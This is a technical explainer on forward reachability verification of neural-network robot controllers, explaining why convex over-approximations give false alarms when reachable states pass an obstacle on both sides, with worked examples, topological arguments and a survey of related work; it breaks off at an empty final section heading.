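# Why forward reachability verification of neural-network controllers is too conservative around obstacles

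## What forward reachability verification does

Forward reachability verification is a method for proving that a machine steered by a neural network cannot enter a dangerous state. An analyst chooses a region of starting states and, for each time step up to a fixed horizon, computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in at that step. The analyst then checks that none of these sets contains a dangerous state.

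The demand for such proofs comes from robotics. Engineers have trained networks to walk robots over varied terrain and to recover quadrotors from aggressive manoeuvres, but *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard training procedures come with no safety guarantee. Simulation can reveal a crash, but a finite number of runs leaves the states between them unchecked. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) still describes forward reachability as a dominant approach to verifying neural-network controllers.

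### The loop and its sets

A neural feedback loop is a system whose control input at each step comes from a neural network that takes the current state as its input. Write x(t) for the state at step t (a list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity), π for the network, and f for the dynamics, the rule by which the machine responds to a control input. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Many tools assume linear dynamics, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c, where u(t) = π(x(t)) and the matrices are known. The network is then the only nonlinear part. It usually consists of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix, add a vector, and apply a simple function to every entry, most commonly the ReLU, max(0, y). A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on each one.

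A standard test problem is the double integrator, a point on a line whose control input is its acceleration. In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) controlled the point with a neural network with two hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, which they trained on 2,420 examples to imitate a conventional controller. The point starts between positions 2.5 and 3 with a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. They wanted to prove that from every such start the point gets close to the origin in six steps, while its position stays between −5 and 5 and its speed stays at or below 1.

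Three sets turn a question like this into mathematics. The initial set X₀ holds the starting states, and the avoid set A holds the states that count as a collision or other failure. The forward reachable set R(t) holds every state the loop can be in at step t, starting anywhere in X₀:

R(0) = X₀, and R(t+1) = { f(x, π(x)) : x in R(t) }.

The loop is safe over N steps if R(t) and A have no state in common for any t from 0 to N. Some specifications also require R(N) to lie inside a goal set, but the avoid set is the one that matters for obstacles.

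### One verification run

Tools rarely work with R(t) itself. They compute an over-approximation S(t), a set guaranteed to contain R(t) and usually larger. The procedure of Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, is typical:

1. Set S(0) equal to the initial set.
2. Bound the network over S(t), by finding simple functions that lie above and below its output for every state in S(t). This step is the relaxation.
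3. Push S(t) through the dynamics, allowing any control input between the bounds.
4. Enclose the result in a shape of the chosen kind and call it S(t+1).
5. Test S(t+1) against the avoid set. If they do not meet, go back to step 2, until the horizon.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a cart at position x on a line moves by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Its controller, π(x) = −0.5 · max(0, x), has a single hidden neuron. The cart moves halfway to zero at each step if it is to the right of zero, and otherwise stays where it is. The initial set is the interval [−1, 1], and a wall covers everything from −1.2 leftwards. The cart is safe because it never goes below −1. The true reachable set after one step is [−1, 0.5].

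With the crudest possible bounds, the neuron's output over [−1, 1] lies between 0 and 1, so the control input lies between −0.5 and 0. Adding any such input to any position in [−1, 1] gives a value in [−1.5, 1]. This interval overlaps the wall, so the check fails.

The surplus arises because the calculation pairs the input −0.5, which the network produces only at x = 1, with the position −1, where it produces 0. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this because, except in pathological examples, a controller would not apply both of its extremes at every state. If the bounds on the control input are straight lines in x instead of constants, the same step can return exactly [−1, 0.5], and the cart passes.

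A pass is a proof because none of the procedure's approximations drops a reachable state. Suppose S(t) contains R(t). Then the bounds on the network hold at every state in R(t), so the set produced by steps 3 and 4 contains R(t+1). Since S(0) equals R(0), the containment holds at every step. If S(t) misses the avoid set, R(t) does too. The proof applies only to the model at its time steps. It doesn't rule out collisions between time steps or collisions that occur because f misdescribes the machine.

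A failed check does not show whether the system is safe. The overlap between S(t) and the avoid set may include a state that the loop reaches, or it may lie entirely in the part of S(t) outside R(t). That excess is the conservatism of the over-approximation. A failed check on a safe system is a false alarm, as happened for the cart with constant bounds. To resolve an "undecided" result, the analyst has to find a real collision by simulation or compute tighter sets and repeat the check.

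### The cost of exact sets

Computing R(t) exactly would avoid false alarms, and with a ReLU network and linear dynamics this is possible in principle for any fixed number of steps. The image of a polyhedron (a flat-sided set) under a ReLU network is a finite union of polyhedra (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024, *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*), and linear dynamics preserve that form. The difficulty is the number of polyhedra. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero, so the 15 hidden neurons of the double-integrator network allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Fewer than a thousand of them can occur in a two-dimensional state space, but that limit rises steeply with the dimension and the size of the network, and every further step can split each polyhedron again.

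A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) studied a single pass through a ReLU network and asked whether any input from one set, described by linear inequalities, gives an output in another. They repaired an earlier proof that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. They also showed that it stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output. In their argument, the hardness comes from having to determine which neurons are active. Once that is guessed, what remains is a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, or finding any point that satisfies them), which can be solved in polynomial time. Accepting a small error does not help, since *DNN Verification,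 Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that reachability within a tolerance is also NP-complete for a wide class of activation functions.

Schilling and Zimmermann proved that when a network runs in a closed loop with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it ever reaches a target set. This holds even with a single starting state, a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and dynamics that take the network's output as the next state. In their proof, each pass through the network carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable. A fixed horizon avoids this result when the dynamics are linear. When they are nonlinear, the problem is undecidable even over a bounded time, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled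 Systems* (2020), which therefore uses a sound over-approximation.

### Why the computed sets are convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex. A ring is not, and neither is a pair of separate discs. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it; in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the set. Most over-approximations come from a few convex families:

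- A box has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate separately.
- A polytope is a bounded set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, each of which can supply one flat face.
- A zonotope is what a point sweeps out when it can move independently along each of several fixed segments, which makes it a polytope symmetric about its centre.
- An ellipsoid is a ball after stretching, rotation and shifting.

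Forward reachability verification is attractive because its computations are tractable. To enclose the next set in a polytope whose faces have given directions, a tool must compute how far the next state can extend in each direction. Once affine functions bound the network, that distance is at most the maximum of a linear function of the current state. Finding this maximum over a polytope is a linear program. Over a box, Everett and colleagues have a formula that gives the same bounds about ten times faster without a solver. Checking whether the enclosure intersects a polytopal obstacle is also a linear program, which looks for a point that satisfies the inequalities of both sets. Ellipsoids lead to other convex programs, which are also tractable.

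Convexity also helps with soundness. When a solver maximises a linear function over a convex set, any local maximum is the global one. Over a non-convex set, the solver could stop at a lower local maximum and return a bound that some reachable state exceeds, which would invalidate the proof.

The best family depends on the problem. Hu and colleagues got very tight polytopes by choosing the face directions well, but they warn that good directions can be prohibitively hard to find in high dimensions, where ellipsoids scale better.

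### Reach-SDP and Reach-LP

Early work on verifying neural networks mostly bounded the output of a network in isolation. Around 2018 researchers began to verify the network together with the machine it controls. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) alternated between a reachability computation for the network and one for the machine. In 2019 the tool Verisig translated sigmoid networks (whose neurons use a smooth S-shaped function) into a form that existing verifiers for mixed continuous and discrete systems could handle, while ReachNN approximated the network by polynomials.

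Hu and colleagues introduced Reach-SDP in 2020 and described it as, to their knowledge, the first method for these loops based on convex optimisation. It uses the fact that y = max(0, x) holds exactly when y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. Reach-SDP takes a weighted combination of such conditions for all the neurons and searches for the weights and the enclosing set together. It does this by solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns include matrices. Any solution proves that the enclosing set contains every possible next state. Besides the double integrator, Hu and colleagues verified a six-dimensional quadrotor model with a controller that had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, over ten steps of 0.1 seconds each.

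Semidefinite programs are slow, and Reach-LP replaced them with linear ones. It appeared first in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) and then in the longer article by Everett and colleagues. Reach-LP takes affine bounds on the network from CROWN, a tool for analysing networks in isolation, substitutes them into the dynamics, and solves two linear programs for each face direction at each step. On the double integrator, Everett and colleagues measured the following (a lower error means a tighter set):

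| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN, which bounds network and dynamics separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP with the initial set split into 16 parts | 0.263 | 34 |

On these runtimes, Reach-LP is about 2,500 times faster than Reach-SDP (the article's figure is 4,000), but its sets are seven to eight times looser. With the initial set split, Reach-LP produces tighter sets than Reach-SDP and is still far faster. The gap between the first row and the others is the cart's problem on a larger scale, repeated over several steps.

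### The free space around an obstacle

These large gains did not eliminate false alarms. In his MIT thesis, *BReach-LP* (2023), Nicholas Rober wrote that forward methods "can be prohibitively conservative in non-convex settings such as obstacle avoidance". "Non-convex" here describes the free space, meaning all the states outside the avoid set, although the obstacle itself may be a convex disc or box. A point to the left of the obstacle and a point to its right are both free, but the segment between them runs through the obstacle.

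In the double integrator problem, by contrast, the permitted states form a box, with position between −5 and 5 and velocity between −1 and 1, and the avoid set is everything outside it. If all the reachable states at some step lie in the box, their convex hull does too, because the box is convex. Replacing the exact reachable set with its hull at that step therefore cannot cause a false alarm. Any false alarm must come from loose bounds on the network or from carrying an enlarged set forward into later steps. The quadrotor's limits on position and velocity also form a box, so neither of the problems on which Reach-SDP first succeeded had an obstacle in the middle of the free space.

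The argument no longer holds with an obstacle there, because the hull of the reachable states can overlap the obstacle even when none of the states do. This happens in Rober, Everett and How (2022), *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, where a robot passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts.

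## Why one convex set cannot pass an obstacle on both sides

Suppose a control loop can be in state p or state q at step t, depending on where it started, and the line segment from p to q passes through the avoid set. Every convex over-approximation of the reachable set at that step then overlaps the avoid set, so the check fails even if the tool bounds the network exactly.

Let m = (1 − λ)p + λq, with λ between 0 and 1, be a point where the segment between the reachable states p and q meets the avoid set A. An over-approximation S(t) contains every reachable state, including p and q. If S(t) is convex, it also contains the segment between them, including m. Since m is also in A, S(t) and A overlap.

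The check fails even if the loop never reaches m and every reachable state is safe. Bounding the control input with straight lines instead of constants removed the cart's false alarm, but no such improvement removes this one.

Reach-LP shows how little tighter bounds can help here. Everett and colleagues write down the ideal version of its one-step calculation, which finds the furthest next state in each face direction under the true network instead of under affine bounds. They call this problem intractable in practice. Even if a tool could solve it exactly, for every direction and over the exact set of current states, the result would be the convex hull of the next reachable set, which contains m.

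An older method, from *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018), comes close to this ideal. It computes the exact union of polytopes, but that union soon grows too large, so the paper also gives a safety test based on convex hulls that needs less computation. When p and q are on opposite sides of an obstacle, this second test fails even though the network has not been relaxed.

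Adapting the enclosure's face directions has the same limit. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) acknowledges that the reachable sets of these loops are non-convex, but encloses each one in a single polytope whose face directions can change from step to step. Better directions bring the polytope closer to the set's convex hull, but the polytope must still contain the whole hull.

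### The separation test

Some convex set can certify step t if and only if the convex hull of R(t) does not intersect the avoid set, because every convex over-approximation of R(t) contains that hull.

For a convex obstacle, an equivalent test that is easier to picture is whether a hyperplane separates the reachable states from the obstacle. A hyperplane is the set of points x with a · x = b, for a fixed direction a and number b, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If every reachable state satisfies a · x < b and every point of the obstacle satisfies a · x > b, then the half-space a · x ≤ b is a convex set that contains R(t) and misses the obstacle. Conversely, if the hull and the obstacle are disjoint and closed, and at least one is bounded, then such an a and b exist by the separating hyperplane theorem. The hull is closed and bounded whenever the initial set is and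 the loop is continuous.

In the plane, a single convex set can certify a step only if a straight line separates all the reachable states from the whole obstacle. If some reachable states are ten metres to the left of a post and others are ten metres to the right, no such line exists, and the step cannot be certified despite the wide clearance.

An analyst can also diagnose this failure with little computation by simulating runs of the system. If the segment between two runs' states at the same step crosses the obstacle, no convex enclosure can certify that step. Finding no such pair does not prove that a convex enclosure would work, because the runs are only a sample.

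When a line separates a group of states from an obstacle, some convex set contains the states and avoids the obstacle, but a set of a particular shape, such as a box, may not. A box has no slanted faces, so the smallest box around a diagonal group of states can overlap an obstacle that a slanted line would clear. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has to pass two circular obstacles on its way to the origin. The obstacles' radii, originally 2.2 and 1.6, were both enlarged by the same amount. The best configuration verified safety up to an enlargement of 0.29, and the paper notes that no method that uses boxes could get beyond 0.33, so tighter bounds could have added at most 0.04. A polytope with well-chosen slanted faces might exceed that limit. In the verified cases, a line separated each box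 from each obstacle, so the robot's possible positions at any single step never lay on opposite sides of the same obstacle.

### The ground-robot experiment

The experiment by Rober and colleagues that made the two-sided case prominent uses a very simple robot. Its state x is its position (p_x, p_y) in the plane, and its control input u is a velocity. With one-second steps, the dynamics are x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The obstacle is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates.

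They first wrote down a vector field, a rule that assigns a velocity to every position, that steers around the square:

u_x = clip(1 + 2p_x / r²)

u_y = clip(p_y / r² + 2 · sign(p_y) · g(p_x))

Here r² = p_x² + p_y², clip cuts values off at −1 and 1, and g(p_x) = e^z / (1 + e^z)² with z = −p_x/2 − 2. The 1 in the first line drives the robot to the right, and the term after it slows the robot as it approaches the obstacle from the left. Both terms in the second line push it away from the horizontal axis, upwards if it is above the axis and downwards if it is below. The function g is a smooth bump with a peak of 1/4 at p_x = −4, so its push is strongest, at half a unit per step, well before the robot reaches the square. (The earlier conference paper by Rober and colleagues has +2 in place of −2 in z, which would put the peak on the far side of the obstacle.)

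They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to imitate this field. The training data were 100,000 positions, drawn uniformly from the square between −10 and 10, and the field's velocity at each position. The network, not the field, controls the robot in the experiment.

Reach-LP analysed two initial sets, both boxes with a half-width of 0.5. The box centred at (−5, 1) lies entirely above the horizontal axis. All its trajectories pass above the obstacle, the computed sets follow them closely, and Reach-LP certifies the robot as safe. From the box centred at (−5, 0), some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below it. The computed sets cover both groups and the space between them, so they overlap the obstacle and certification fails. In the conference version, the check covers nine steps and the failed run took half a second. A backward computation on the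 same network confirmed that the robot is also safe when it starts in the second box.

The start (−5, 0.5) is on the edge the two boxes share, so it belongs to both. The network moves the robot from there in the same way each time. The verdict changes because the other starts in each box are different.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry, however. Affine bounds fit the network worst near the axis, where it switches quickly from "up" to "down", and Reach-LP carries any excess into later steps. The sets that hit the obstacle may therefore be much larger than the hull of the true reachable set. In the conference version, Reach-LP failed even with the initial set split into a 4 × 4 grid. Rober and colleagues expected the forward methods of Chelsea Sidrane and colleagues to behave similarly on a nonlinear version of the robot. Those methods use mixed-integer programs (linear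 programs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers), which can encode a ReLU network exactly, so loose network bounds would not explain a failure there. But this was a prediction, and it does not separate the causes either.

### Seven steps with the ideal field

Iterating the vector field directly does separate them, because there is no network to relax. The positions in this example were calculated from the formula and are not results that Rober and colleagues published.

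At (−5, 0.5), r² is 25.25. The horizontal velocity is 1 − 10/25.25 = 0.60, and the vertical velocity is 0.5/25.25 + 2 × 0.235 = 0.49. The robot therefore moves to (−4.40, 0.99). The field is symmetric about the axis, so a robot that starts from (−5, −0.5) follows the mirror image, and the midpoint between the two robots stays on the axis. The table continues the calculation and adds a robot that starts on the axis.

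| Step | From (−5, 0.5) | Midpoint with its mirror image | From (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−5.00, 0.50) | (−5.00, 0) | (−5.00, 0) |
| 1 | (−4.40, 0.99) | (−4.40, 0) | (−4.40, 0) |
| 2 | (−3.83, 1.53) | (−3.83, 0) | (−3.85, 0) |
| 3 | (−3.28, 2.12) | (−3.28, 0) | (−3.37, 0) |
| 4 | (−2.71, 2.75) | (−2.71, 0) | (−2.97, 0) |
| 5 | (−2.07, 3.38) | (−2.07, 0) | (−2.64, 0) |
| 6 | (−1.34, 4.00) | (−1.34, 0) | (−2.40, 0) |
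| 7 | (−0.49, 4.55) | (−0.49, 0) | (−2.23, 0) |
| 8 | (0.47, 5.02) | (0.47, 0) | (−2.13, 0) |
| 9 | (1.47, 5.39) | (1.47, 0) | (−2.07, 0) |

At step 7 the robots are at (−0.49, 4.55) and (−0.49, −4.55), each more than three units from the obstacle. Their midpoint, (−0.49, 0), is inside the obstacle. Any convex set that contains both robots also contains that midpoint, so no convex over-approximation can certify step 7. The same is true of step 8.

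The separation test gives the same result. For a direction a = (a₁, a₂), the smallest value of a · x over the obstacle is −|a₁| − |a₂|, and the larger of the two values at the robots' positions is −0.49a₁ + 4.55|a₂|. A separating line would need a nonzero a for which the second value is smaller than the first. No such a exists, because the second value is at least −0.49|a₁| + 4.55|a₂|, which is greater than −|a₁| − |a₂| whenever a is nonzero.

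### The shape of the true reachable set

For the ideal field, the reachable set at step 7 is nearly two separate pieces, because sign(p_y) jumps at the axis. A robot at (−5, 0) gets no vertical push, while one just above it gets an upward push of 0.47.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jump. In some strip around the axis, it outputs all the velocities in between. The initial box is connected (all in one piece), and a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets, so the robot's true reachable set under the network is connected at every step. The groups above and below the obstacle are the two ends of a single band.

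Replacing the jump in the field with a steep ramp through zero shows roughly where the band runs. A robot on the axis stays on it, and its horizontal velocity is 1 + 2/p_x while p_x < −1. This velocity is zero at p_x = −2, so the robot stalls there. In the last column of the table, the robot approaches (−2, 0), and the remaining distance roughly halves at each of the final steps. Robots that start very slightly above the axis follow it for a while and then turn upwards, and the closer they start to the axis, the later they leave it.

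After seven steps, by the same kind of arithmetic, the states reached from starting points between (−5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5) lie along a C-shaped curve. The upper half goes from its tip at (−0.49, 4.55) through about (−0.86, 4.01), (−1.88, 2.21) and (−2.20, 0.95) to (−2.23, 0), close to the stall point. The lower half is its mirror image. The states reached from the rest of the initial box thicken the curve into a band. The curve stays more than one unit away from the obstacle, which is in the opening of the C.

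Simulation could easily miss the back of the C. If the ramp reaches full strength 0.1 units from the axis, only about one in 40,000 of the starts on that segment is still within one unit of the axis after seven steps, so a few hundred random runs would almost certainly show two separate bundles. A gentler ramp would leave more robots near the axis. The trained network's stall point and the course of its band may differ from the ideal ones, but its band must still be connected. Continuity tends to force some state between the groups to stall or collide, even with a different formula.

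The failure persists because of the stalled robot. By step 9 the two outer robots have passed the obstacle, and the segment between them, at p_x = 1.47, no longer touches it. But the robot that started on the axis is still at (−2.07, 0), and the triangle formed by the three positions contains the entire obstacle in its interior. As long as that robot stays on the near side while the other two move right, the hull intersects the obstacle at every later step, so a longer horizon does not help certify the two-sided start.

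As the triangle suggests, checking pairs of states is not enough for sets in several pieces. But if a reachable set in the plane is connected, and its hull contains an obstacle point m that is not in the set itself, then m lies on the segment between two reachable states. Seen from m, the directions to the reachable states form an unbroken arc. If no two of these directions were opposite, the arc would fit within a half-circle without including both of its ends, and m would lie outside the hull. So two reachable states lie in opposite directions from m, and the segment between them passes through it. With the ramped field at step 9, one such pair is a robot position on the upper arm of the C, directly above the obstacle's centre, and its mirror image directly below.

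### Why the effect needs room to go round

The cart on a line cannot show this effect. Its state is a single number, so if the starting positions form a single interval and the closed loop is continuous, the reachable positions at each step also form an interval. An interval is already convex, so the hull adds nothing to it, and any overlap between the hull and an obstacle is a real collision. For example, if one starting position puts the cart to the left of an obstacle at step t and another puts it to the right, some starting position between them puts it inside the obstacle at that step.

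Adding a second state variable does not necessarily change this. The double integrator's reachable sets lie in the position-velocity plane. An obstacle on the track rules out a range of positions at every velocity, so it forms a strip across the whole plane. A connected reachable set with states on both sides of the strip must cross it, so an alarm is correct. If all the states are on one side, their convex hull is too, so convexity alone causes no alarm.

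The ground robot differs because its obstacle is limited in both directions and surrounded by free space. The reachable band can bend around the square without touching it, but the band's convex hull fills in the bend. Mobile robots and drones usually face obstacles of this kind.

### Forward methods that keep the gap

In the longer article, Rober and colleagues generalized from their experiment, writing that they were "not aware of any methods to consider the space between the sets of trajectories". The conference paper has a similar remark about removing the regions between the trajectories and certifying the robot as safe.

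This remark is correct for tools that use one convex set per step, as the convex-hull argument shows, but it is too strong for forward reachability in general, because some methods can represent the gap. Four years earlier, *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* had given an exact algorithm that covers linear dynamics with a ReLU controller, the class to which this robot belongs. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022), from the same year as the remark, computed exact non-convex reachable sets for that class. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gave a related construction.

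The article's introduction makes a narrower claim than the remark. It says that eight of the ten works it cites on forward reachability represent each reachable set by a single convex set. The tool by Everett and colleagues, which failed in the experiment, also returns a union of sets when it splits the starting set, and a union can have a gap in it. Rober and colleagues considered splitting but judged it difficult in practice, because the cells would have to divide exactly along the network's decision boundary, which separates the states it steers over the obstacle from those it steers under it.

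## What a continuous controller does between left and right

The vector field that steers the ground robot jumps at the horizontal axis, but the network that imitates it is continuous. A standard feedforward network alternates affine maps with functions such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. These are all continuous, so their composition is too.

By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function on an interval takes every value between its values at the two ends. If the network outputs a vertical velocity of 0.47 at the top of a short segment across the axis and −0.47 at the bottom, it outputs 0 somewhere on the segment, which steers the robot neither up nor down. More training can narrow the strip where the output goes from 0.47 to −0.47 but cannot remove it. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, meaning its output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the strip is at least 0.94/L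 wide.

The theorem applies to one number at a time. A command with two components can follow a curved path from one value to another, so the commands between "up" and "down" may include one to reverse.

The network may give a neutral command at one step and still turn the robot aside at the next, so showing that some starting state fails to get past the obstacle requires following whole trajectories.

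### A loop around the obstacle

In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag describes a dog trying to reach a cat behind a rectangular obstacle. If the dog's direction depends only on its position, it must switch abruptly between going left and going right at some position. A similar argument applies to any connected initial set in the plane.

Suppose that the robot passes above the obstacle from start a and below it from start b, and that a path inside the initial set joins a to b. Suppose also that from every start on this path the robot reaches an obstacle-free goal region on the far side by time T, without a collision. Four curves then form a closed loop:

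1. the trajectory from a to its end point a′;
2. the curve of end points, from a′ to b′, for all the starts on the path;
3. the trajectory from b, followed backwards from b′;
4. the path of starts, from b back to a.

This loop surrounds the obstacle, so it cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. But the suppositions also imply that it can shrink to a point in free space. Let s, between 0 and 1, label the starts on the path, and let Φ(s, t) be the robot's position at time t from start s. The four curves are the images under Φ of the four sides of a rectangle, with s from 0 to 1 and t from 0 to T. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, so does the loop, and it passes only through positions that the robot can occupy, all of which are free. The suppositions therefore contradict each other, so from some start between a and b, the robot must collide, stall or turn back.

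To make the argument exact, we can measure the robot's direction as an angle seen from the obstacle's centre, with 0° directly to the left, and track it continuously without resetting after a full turn. Going over the top to the far side changes the angle by about −180°, and going underneath changes it by about +180°. If no trajectory has run through the centre, the angle at time T is a continuous function of s. By the intermediate value theorem, it is 0° for some start, and the robot from that start is still directly to the left of the obstacle. Under the ideal field, this is the robot that stalls near (−2, 0). This start may change with T, but if robots that have passed never come back, there is at least one start from which the robot never passes.

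Four features of the setting matter here:

- **Motion between steps.** The ground robot moves in one-second steps, so the argument joins successive positions with straight segments. A segment through the centre of the square, with both ends outside the square, would need a step of more than two units in one coordinate. The field's velocities never exceed one. A faster robot could jump over a thin obstacle, and then the argument would fail.
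- **Determinism.** Each start must lead to a single trajectory.
- **Continuity.** The trajectory must depend continuously on the start. The controller may also read a clock, because Φ stays continuous. Sontag notes that time-varying feedback often overcomes other obstructions to continuous control, but it does not help with this one.
- **A connected initial set.** Two separate boxes of starts, one for each side, cause no contradiction.

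This is consistent with the backward computation that certified the ground robot from the box around (−5, 0). Robots starting in that box pass the obstacle on both sides and none collides, so at least one must remain on the near side.

### Navigation functions

Roboticists met this obstruction long before neural controllers, in work on potential fields, where a robot moves downhill on a function that is low at the goal and high at the obstacles. A badly chosen function has other minima that trap the robot. *Exact robot navigation using cost functions* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1988) shows how to avoid them when the obstacles are any finite number of separate balls inside a ball-shaped workspace, in any dimension. Its function divides a power of the distance to the goal by a product of terms that are zero at the obstacles' surfaces and the outer wall. If the power is high enough, the goal is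 the only minimum.

The slope still vanishes at other points, such as saddles. A robot that starts exactly on a path into a saddle stops there. These starts have measure zero (in the plane, they cover no area), and Rimon and Koditschek cite an earlier topological argument that no smooth vector field can eliminate them. *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) extended the construction to every space that can be smoothly deformed into such a world of balls.

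*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) recalls that unwanted equilibria are unavoidable for any continuous vector field that does not change with time, not just for potential fields. Sontag derives the same limit from a theorem of Milnor. The set of starting points from which a robot converges to a stable point must be a smooth deformation of the whole plane (or the whole space), which is impossible for a plane with a rectangle removed.

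The exceptional starts do not always have measure zero. In *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024), the robot gets past an obstacle that curves strongly on the side facing it, but converges to the unwanted equilibrium in front of a flat or non-convex one. Training does not guarantee that a network's exceptional strip is thin.

### Policy bifurcation

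*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop argument to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. "Policy bifurcation" here means an abrupt change of command at a decision boundary. The paper pairs each reachable state with the time at which the system reaches it and studies loops in the resulting set. If the policy and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, every trajectory is safe, and all trajectories are at time T in a goal region where loops can shrink to a point, then every loop in the set can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle.

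Zou and colleagues derive two theorems from this. The first applies to initial sets like the ground robot's. If the best trajectories go round both sides of the obstacle and so form a loop that cannot shrink to a point, no continuous policy can reproduce them all. A continuous policy can still be safe and successful if it goes round the same side from every start, although some routes will be longer. Under the second theorem, no continuous policy can be safe and successful from every start if the initial set contains a closed curve around the obstacle.

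The one-sided detour is a counterexample to the abstract's stronger claim that a feasible policy must be bifurcated whenever the free space has a hole in it. The theorems also do not imply that a collision must occur, because the condition that all robots arrive also fails if some robot stalls. This matters for verification because a check against an avoid set does not require the robot to arrive.

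In the experiments, the continuous policies led to collisions. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to drive round an obstacle on its reference path. Zou and colleagues compared a continuous policy with their bifurcated policy, which outputs several weighted candidate commands and applies the one with the highest weight, so its command can jump. They started the vehicle on the centre line and 0.01 m to either side. The continuous policy varied its steering smoothly across these starts and violated the safety constraint, while the bifurcated policy turned clearly to one side.

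The two policies had earned comparable rewards in training, and both had seemed safe when tested from random starts, but the dangerous starts lay in a band less than a centimetre wide. Zou and colleagues also tried both kinds of policy on a real mobile robot moving at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle from the sides but hit it from a central start. It avoided the obstacle from all of these starts under the bifurcated policy.

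### A third dimension, chance and memory

In three dimensions, the loop formed by a left and a right trajectory can slide over the top of a ball and shrink to a point, which it cannot do around a disc in the plane. A continuous controller can therefore steer robots from some starting points left, from others right, and from those in between over the top, without any getting stuck. The convex-hull problem remains, because the segment between a robot on the left and one on the right can still run through the ball. A false alarm can therefore occur even when every robot passes safely.

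The robot again fails to pass the ball from some start if the starts fill a disc facing the ball and the robot passes on all sides from starts on the rim. The trajectories from the rim, together with the disc and the end positions, form a closed surface around the ball, so the failing start lies inside the disc. A pillar from floor to ceiling acts like an obstacle in the plane, because a loop around it cannot slide off.

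*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) gives a separate argument for random controllers. It studies robot controllers that turn images and an instruction into movements. Many of these draw random noise and map it continuously to an action, which may be a whole planned trajectory. If some noise values give a valid path to the left and others a valid path to the right, with forbidden paths in between, then an open set of noise values gives forbidden paths, and the controller has a nonzero probability of producing one.

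Soh and Lim also give a lower bound on the probability of an invalid action. They assume that the two groups of valid actions are at least 2W apart, with only forbidden actions within W of either group, and that the action changes by at most L per unit of noise. For normally distributed noise and two equally likely sides, their bound reduces to 2F(W/L) − 1, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With W/L = 0.1, at least about 8% of the actions are invalid. The bound applies only where the in-between actions are forbidden, so it does not apply far from the obstacle, where a single small movement straight ahead is allowed.

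One proposed remedy is for the controller to make a discrete choice between left and right before its continuous part runs. If it draws a side once and keeps to it, each outcome is an ordinary continuous controller that can pass the obstacle on the same side from every starting state, and an analyst can verify the two outcomes separately.

The loop argument also doesn't apply to a deterministic controller that jumps at the decision boundary. But if the controller doesn't store its choice, small errors in the measured position can make it alternate between left and right as the robot approaches the obstacle. Berkane and colleagues avoid this by storing a mode with three values, one for heading straight to the target and two for going round an obstacle. The conditions for entering and leaving a mode differ, which stops the controller from switching rapidly back and forth. They proved that a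 point robot among separate ellipsoidal obstacles reaches the target safely from any starting point outside the obstacles, in two or more dimensions.

The loop argument fails here because the stored value jumps. It still applies to a recurrent network that updates its memory continuously and begins with the same memory from every start, because the network's trajectories then depend continuously on the start.

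*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) combines a learned choice of side with a stored one. A network proposes a side for each nearby obstacle. The controller then plans one trajectory for the proposal and one for its previous choice, and keeps the previous choice unless the proposal scores clearly better on the planner's objective. Every command comes from one of these plans, never directly from the network. In 100 simulated runs, the controller achieved 93% of the success rate of a method that plans for every combination of sides. The method does not prove safety, because the planner may violate its safety constraints at a penalty.

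### The angle-wraparound defect

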